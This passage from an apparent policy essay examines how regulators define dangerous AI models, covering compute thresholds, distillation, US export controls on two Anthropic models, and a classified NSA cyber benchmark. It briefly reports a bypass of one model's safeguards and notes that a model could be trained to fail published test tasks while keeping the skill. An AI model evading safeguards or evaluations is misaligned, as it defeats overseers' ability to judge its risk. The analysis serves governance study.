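| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | 3.1 × 10^21 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability after somebody has reached it. Followers know that the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Developers at the frontier lack these advantages. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for the EU, which wants to supervise abilities that large models already have. A treaty that stopped training before a dangerous ability existed would depend more on the frontier rate, because there would be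 no dangerous model to copy.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that g is the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this while looking for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the required compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total under 100.

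Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high level of error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level, which takes more training. When they extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for large training runs in 2023, the total efficiency gain since 2012 came to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

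If this is right, large developers have gained far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain chips would have made in that time at their traditional pace. A regulator who applied a g measured on the largest models to someone with a handful of chips would overestimate that person's gains. The measured gain also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement seems to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

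The experiments were small, however. The transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes in its review. The study also included no experiments on training data or post-training. Epoch AI suspects that better data explain much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, the study's results would be less reassuring for a regulator, since small developers can use good data too. The study is a strong reason to distrust any single value of g, but a weaker reason to expect small developers to stay behind.

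### Training compute and price

News reports often confuse the compute needed to train a model with the price of using one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure cannot go into the erosion formula because it measures price rather than training operations. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when engineers run models more efficiently, or when competition cuts profits.

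Training compute and the price of using a model can move in opposite directions. A developer that halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as much text doubles the training compute, by the formula C = 6 × N × D. The smaller model is more likely to be above a compute threshold, but it is cheaper to use because it takes about half as many operations to produce each token.

Earlier price estimates varied as much as the training estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one finding that prices for a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level, and another that they fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another. Its own estimate for efficiency alone, which excludes the effect of cheaper hardware and covers only open models, is about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online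 essay, lists this estimate next to Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time and a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The numbers are close, but the 3-fold estimate is about running models and the halving time is about training them, so their agreement does little to confirm either.

### More models above the threshold

Larger training budgets are pushing more models above compute thresholds, even though efficiency gains allow models of the same ability to fall below them. In 2020 developers trained only two models with more than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. In 2023 they released more than 40. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 by May 2025. Epoch AI has also identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above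 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk.

In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. In its forecast for that threshold, Epoch expected the largest training run to grow about 4.6-fold a year, mostly because hardware spending was roughly tripling. It assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one much as they had been since 2010.

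| Date | Forecast total of notable models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | more than 200 |

The forecast leaves out obscure models and counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one. The 2030 figure could be as low as about 60 if investment stalls or above 500 if it booms. Investment had not stalled by late 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its *Our latest work* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4-fold a year.

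Whether the extra models count as over-inclusion depends on the purpose of the rule. The EU's test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2030 will probably be too far behind to belong on the list. If the purpose is to supervise any model that could help to make a weapon, the extra models do belong there, because better methods will make a 10^25 FLOP model of 2030 more capable than one of 2024, and so more likely to be dangerous. The regulator then has hundreds of models to examine and still misses equally capable ones below the threshold.

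### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known model to have reached a high level of ability with less training compute than the EU threshold. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam and the Llama model scored 88.6. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, V3 scored 90 per cent and the Llama model 74.

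The two models are a poor guide to the speed of progress. An 11.5-fold reduction in compute over five months would be about 350-fold over a year, well beyond any sensible estimate. The critic of Scher's method remarked that Meta was widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Much of the gap between the models probably comes from differences between the two companies, and a compute threshold is stricter for a wasteful developer than for a skilled one.

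In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. If post-training took a fifth of the total compute, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8), still less than half the EU threshold. R1 scored 80 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, up from V3's 39 per cent and level with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model a few months before.

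The EU presumes no systemic risk in either DeepSeek-V3 or R1, although the Commission could still designate either as a systemic risk. Epoch AI counts the two as a single model because they share a main training run, and the Commission's guidelines would do the same. This is a sensible way to count training runs, but it gives one entry to two products of very different ability. According to Epoch AI's review, DeepSeek's rapid catch-up with o1 is less mysterious if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if the company also trained on the outputs of other firms' models.

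### Ability from outside the training run

Distillation is one of several ways to add ability that a count of training compute largely misses. The developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI's review cites, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's performance using 3 per cent of the training compute.

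DeepSeek did the same with R1. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to fine-tune smaller models from other companies. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73 per cent on the competition where R1 had scored 80. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, scored only 47. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9), or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a six-thousandth of the EU threshold.

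Distillation, however, requires an existing model for the small model to learn from. A developer can use distillation to reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but the small model will not normally surpass its source. A control on the largest models would therefore also slow the small ones, provided that outsiders could not obtain the large models' outputs. But once a company sells access to a model, anyone with an account can collect its outputs.

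Other kinds of post-training also add more ability than their compute suggests. Epoch AI's review estimates that a single technique can match the effect of 5 to 30 times more training compute, and that the early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10 times more on some science and mathematics tests. Post-training operations usually count toward the legal threshold, but each counts the same as any other, even though one in a well-designed final stage may improve a particular skill more than thousands in the main run.

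Tools can raise a model's ability without further training. A scaffold is ordinary software that lets a model search files, run code, read the results and try again. In 2024 researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on a large set of real software faults. The model fixed 1.3 per cent of them when it had to write each repair in one go. With the same weights and training compute, it fixed 12.5 per cent when it used a scaffold called SWE-agent.

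The remaining source is inference compute. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try the same problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working way to break into a program in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the user can check each attempt by running it. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent. This method works much less well when checking is slow, as with a recipe that someone has to test in a laboratory.

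Running many long attempts takes very little compute compared with training. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so a token takes roughly 7.4 × 10^10 operations. A hundred attempts of 20,000 tokens each take about 1.5 × 10^17 operations in total, less than a ten-millionth of what it took to train the model. In a larger example from Ansari, an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length.

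Ansari compared the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes any duty based on inference. The definition in California's SB 53 also counts only training compute. An inference threshold would be hard to write because the developer does not know before release how long users will run the model or how many copies they will start, and never finds out if the weights are public. Cloud companies could keep records of heavy use, and Ansari considers most of the 20 monitoring and control methods in *Beyond Training* technically available already. But none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

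Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses enormous amounts of inference compute, the user will need a large cluster, and a government that monitors large clusters for training will already be monitoring that cluster. This would not help with a model that is dangerous in ordinary use, because a model may take 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run, as Barnett notes. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card already trail the frontier by a year or less.

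### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Risk also depends heavily on how people use a model after training. DeepSeek's models and the Princeton scaffold support her argument. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts and propose changing how the threshold works.

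*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly lower the threshold as methods improve. The panel would run a broad set of ability tests and, when a model reached a known score with less compute than before, reduce the threshold to match. The EU already has a quick legal procedure for changing its threshold.

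This would keep the threshold close to a fixed level of ability, but each update would come late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Setting the threshold in advance means choosing a value of g, and after two years, values of 3 and 60 give thresholds that differ by a factor of 400. A lower threshold also covers far more models. At 10^23 FLOP, the EU would have had to supervise more than 300 in 2025. Barnett describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model and controls on compute would probably be unworkable. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, as do some draft treaties.

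A threshold tied to the largest training run, the option that Erben and colleagues considered, would keep the number of models it catches manageable. In its main scenario, Epoch AI expects 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 3 in its low scenario and 56 in its high scenario. A small office could examine 11 models a year.

But a relative threshold can rise while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. If the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that is 10^25. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold is about 2.1 × 10^26 after two years. Even at the slow rate of progress, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start then takes 1.1 × 10^24, about a 190th of the new threshold. If the ability was dangerous at the start, it is now easier to get and no longer supervised. A relative threshold makes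 sense only if society can use the time to prepare for each new ability before it spreads, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a related argument for using a threshold as a filter that triggers tests: developers with the most compute will usually reach a new ability first, so examining their models closely gives everyone else some warning. The erosion formula can be used to estimate how long that warning lasts. If an ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25, the compute needed for that ability falls below the threshold once g^t reaches 10. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, that takes about two years and one month. At 60-fold, it takes less than seven months, which is about how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

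This is the best reply to Hooker because it needs compute to predict ability only for the first model to do something new. But testing cannot find dangerous models that the filter misses, and a threshold of 10^25 would not have triggered any tests of DeepSeek's R1. Tests before release also cannot settle what a model will be able to do later. Someone may write a better scaffold a year afterwards, or run the model for a thousand times longer than the testers did. A company that keeps its weights private can test again and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

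## US export controls on models: a threshold, then two names

Unpublished weights are easier to control, because their developer still holds every authorised copy. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added such weights to its export-control list and defined them by training compute. It never enforced that entry. In June 2026 it restricted two models, which it identified by product name instead.

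### The figure of 10^26

The figure of 10^26 operations entered US policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order described a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its size, at least tens of billions of parameters, and partly by whether it performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons, or could easily be modified to do so. The Commerce Department had to turn this description into technical conditions for a reporting duty. Until it did, the duty applied above 10^26 operations, or above the lower threshold for biological models. No model known at the time had reached 10^26.

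In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security used the same figure, 10^26 operations, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule cites the order only for its definition of model weights, and the bureau justified the threshold on its own grounds. It argued that a lower threshold would be ineffective because the weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. It also expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to threaten national security. The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

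The rule rested on a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it stayed in the regulations after President Trump revoked the order a week later.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. An exporter had to count the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. The notes to the entry derive the formula 6 × N × D from a one-layer example, so two engineers with the same design documents should get nearly the same total. Officials would normally refuse a licence to send such weights abroad, but companies based in 18 partner countries could receive them without a licence if they met security conditions.

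The entry was stricter on distillation than the EU's guidelines, which leave out the training of the parent model. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the exporter also had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the exporter had to add all the compute used to train that model.

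Suppose a company trains a small model with 10^24 operations, and 15 per cent of them use private text from an unpublished model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The total is at least 1.21 × 10^26, so the small model is on the list. If only 9 per cent of the operations use that text, the larger model's operations are not counted, and the total is 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold. This is a reasonable way to catch small models that copy a frontier model's abilities using little compute, but an inspector could not check the percentage without the developer's training records.

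The entry did not cover published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It also exempted models derived from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The bureau's explanation of the rule, in the same document, gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, so extra training of 2.2 × 10^25 operations would exceed one figure but not the other.

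Because published weights were exempt, a developer could take a file off the list by posting it online, without changing the weights or what they could do. By contrast, CFC-12 remains in the ozone treaty's annex even if a company gives it away. The exemption still made sense for an export control, since a licence cannot keep a file from foreigners who have already downloaded it.

A second exemption applied the same reasoning to closed models. It depended on how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a set of widely used benchmarks. The bureau would not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than that. If the number was 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations was exempt. The number could not fall when algorithms improved, so the effective threshold could only rise. Al Ramiah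 and colleagues instead propose lowering a treaty threshold as methods improve, because they aim to keep a dangerous ability under control, while the bureau wanted to protect a lead.

Exporters could not have calculated this number from their models' training records alone, because they would also have needed an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers disagree widely about. The bureau therefore let them rely on official guidance or ask it to classify a model.

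Exporters never had to make these calculations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The bureau formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. For a year and a half, the most detailed definition of a model in US export law stayed in the regulations unenforced, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

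### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the public form and had safeguards against certain requests, including some on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sent those requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of the safeguards, and Quartz (2026) reported that only separately vetted organisations could use it.

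Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence before any export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It also needed one before any export or transfer to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

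Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied with the export control by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The government had already used these letters to block chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when an item might reach the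 military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the problem grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. In its statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying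 the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

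Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute.

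Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter, dated 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an Annex A, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the form with fewer safeguards came back first. Unlike Annex A of the ozone treaty, which lists gases, this annex listed customers. The danger now depended on who was using the model, which could not be determined from the model's name.

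On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, eighteen days after it began. In return, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Anthropic had committed to detecting and fixing security risks, working with the government on standards for future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Fable 5 went back on general sale on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

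Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk of disseminating the model. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was needed.

### A brand name in place of a formula

On the day Lutnick signed the letter, the two names were about as exact as the name of a molecule. Because a definition by name needs no measurement, Anthropic knew within hours which products to switch off, without counting operations or running a test.

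But "Fable 5" is a brand name. The parties to the ozone treaty could handle brand names by listing them, because a chemist could always identify the gas in a cylinder. A model has no chemical formula to identify it by. If Anthropic had renamed Fable 5 to escape the order, nobody would have been fooled, and Lutnick could have sent another letter the same day. The difficult cases are models that have really changed.

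Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, somewhat like two isomers, which the ozone treaty normally covers with one formula. Lutnick's June letter named both products. If he had named only Fable 5, the order would have missed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. He could have covered both without naming Mythos 5 by listing Fable 5 and any other product that runs the same weights.

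When a substance's isomers differ in harm, the Montreal Protocol lists a range of ozone-depleting potentials, and countries have to use the highest. An official could likewise treat every version of a model as if it had no safeguards, roughly as the European Commission does. This approach suits weights that someone might steal, because a thief can take them without the separate software that screens requests. It overstates the risk from a hosted service, whose customers can reach the model only through that software.

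The June order also has no counterpart to the treaty's rule on mixtures. Under that rule, the treatment of a blend depends on what share of it is the listed gas, and on whether the gas is in a finished product or a storage container. When a Fable 5 user asked a question that the safeguards blocked, the answer came from Opus 4.8, which Lutnick had not restricted. Legion's customers used Fable 5 inside another company's product. The wording of the licence requirement gives no way to decide how much of a legal-research tool must come from Fable 5 before a foreign customer needs a licence.

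New versions cause a further problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, again as two forms of one underlying model. If the June order had still been in force, whether it covered them might have depended on which phrase a lawyer read. The letter's phrase "Claude Fable 5 Model" would probably exclude version 5.2, but its phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" would seem to include it. The second phrase could even cover the earlier Mythos model of that spring, although Anthropic read the order as not covering any of its other models. It is also hard to tell from a version number how much a model has changed, since a developer can assign a new number after a new training run or after a few days of fine-tuning.

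Entry 4E091 gave answers, good or bad, to several of these questions.

| Case | Entry 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different safeguards | Same item | Covered only if named |
| Fine-tuned copy of unpublished weights | Covered; the extra training adds to the total | Not stated |
| Compressed copy | Covered | Not stated |
| Model distilled from an unpublished one | Covered if the parent supplied more than 10 per cent of the training and the total reaches 10^26 | Not stated |
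| New version | Covered if the total reaches 10^26 | Depends on which phrase applies |
| Use over the internet | Not restricted | Disputed |

Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and the model often loses little ability. The bureau explicitly treated the compressed weights as the same listed item in its provisions on weights produced abroad.

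A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, could supplement names. It is the closest thing a model has to a chemical formula, because two inspectors with the same file will always get the same code. But changing the last decimal place of one weight changes the code completely and leaves the model's answers practically the same. A list of hashes would therefore identify exact copies and miss all others, including every copy in the table's second and third rows.

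The product changed during the eighteen days but kept its name. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and that it blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July therefore differed from the one Lutnick had restricted in the respect that had worried officials, and an official could not have distinguished the two versions by name alone.

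The named models were also not clearly more dangerous than unlisted ones. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results. If this is right, the list omitted models with the same abilities from the first day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, although the model was not listed and no licence was required.

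### Weights, outputs or access

A list can name a model and still leave it unclear what its owner must not export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three possibilities.

The weights fit the law best because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But when people use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from the models, including researchers the company might need to repair the safeguards.

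The outputs are a second candidate, because US regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter did not mention outputs or specify which controlled items they would help to make. An order based on outputs would also have to separate the few dangerous answers from the millions of harmless ones, but Lutnick blocked them all.

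That leaves access to the running model, which Anthropic understood the order to cover. Under the bureau's earlier opinions on cloud computing, remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict use through a chatbot.

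The government's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory with enough access could use distillation to gradually transfer a model's ability to its own model, even though the weights never move. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with great effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is weaker because distillation has become cheap and routine, but it does show that the existing rules require an actual transfer, not just the possibility of one.

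Mayer Brown raises a fourth reading, in which the controlled item is the model itself, as distinct from its weights or code. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with language models in mind.

The underlying difficulty, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that people abroad can use a capability without possessing the technology. Officials check ordinary exports by serial number and by visiting the buyer's premises, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, but neither method works for a service on a distant server. Access does give a regulator one advantage, because the company can switch it off, as Anthropic did in an evening.

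### Published parameters and the holding category

Mayer Brown suggests a middle course between a private letter and a full rule like the AI Diffusion Rule. Once officials have worked out which technical parameters make a model worrying, the bureau could publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that officials want to control quickly but have not yet placed in a regular entry. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the kind of item, such as D for software. An entry normally lasts a year, though the bureau can extend it.

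The bureau has used the category for AI before. In January 2020 it listed software for training a neural network to find objects in aerial and satellite images. The entry described the functions the software had to perform, without naming a seller or brand, so a company could compare its own product with the description.

A similar entry for models would apply to every developer with a qualifying model, which would address the question from House members about whether the department used one standard for all. Developers could also find out before a release whether they needed a licence. As with chips, though, a company that knows the limit can design a product to stay just below it. Drafting an entry also takes time, whereas Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but doubted that more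 regulation meant more security.

Even if the bureau published parameters that defined a dangerous model perfectly, Congress or a court would still have to decide whether a foreigner who types a question into the model has received a controlled export. The bureau would also have to choose parameters that track the danger. In June, officials were worried about a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The number of training operations is a poor measure of that ability, and a test might be a better one.

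## Capability thresholds: a classified benchmark and company frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability above which a rule applies. If officials fear that a model can find and exploit software flaws, they can give it software to attack and list the model if it succeeds often enough. This definition covers a model distilled with little compute as well as one trained with 10^26 operations if both can do the same damage, and it excludes a very large model that can't. Renaming a model or training it more efficiently doesn't exempt it. Representative Nate Moran's bill on reporting AI incidents defines the models it covers by capability, which the blogger thezvi calls tricky but in theory great in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

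The test is the difficult part because nobody can observe an ability directly. A test score has to serve as a proxy, as training compute does, though the score is a closer one.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name. The order requires several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

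The order also required a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the company can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

The order contains no score, list of tests or description of the abilities that would qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not define its central term. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

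Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that only half of the arrangement is voluntary, because a developer can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored.

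### What is known of the framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Unlike the benchmark and the threshold, the framework is not classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) saw no reason to broadcast it to everyone. Officials showed it to invited companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

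Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out, and officials encouraged the others to submit models as close to release as possible.

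This definition depends partly on what a model can do and partly on how its developer distributes it, since it covers only "closed-source" models. Two models with the same score on the NSA's benchmark would get different treatment if one developer had published its weights, much as entry 4E091 exempted published weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering an extension to open models. Even with that extension, a voluntary scheme would not reach the Chinese developers of many of the best open models. One lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought the scheme was never going to be the right tool for them.

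"State-of-the-art" is a relative term, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls "frontier" a moving benchmark. A model that can break into hospital networks may be state-of-the-art in August and unremarkable by the following spring, even though hospitals are no safer from it. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 also uses a relative test, a place in the top ten of a ranking. A fixed score on a hacking test would avoid this problem. There is no public account of how the NSA's threshold relates to the wording that the companies saw.

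The NSA may want to test more models than the definition covers. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Secrecy

Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but gives the main argument for classifying the benchmark. A hostile state could use a published test to work out which attacks the US government can and cannot detect. Publication would also spoil the test. A developer who wanted to stay off the list could train a model to fail those particular tasks while keeping the underlying skill. An honest developer might collect the answers from the internet along with other training text, making the model look more dangerous than it is.

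Hickok objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Regulators of medicines and vehicles publish their criteria, and courts and outside experts can later examine the records. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that were not briefed may also stay away because they know too little about what they would be joining. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the text published. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use an unpublished standard to hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's.

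The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody qualified to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

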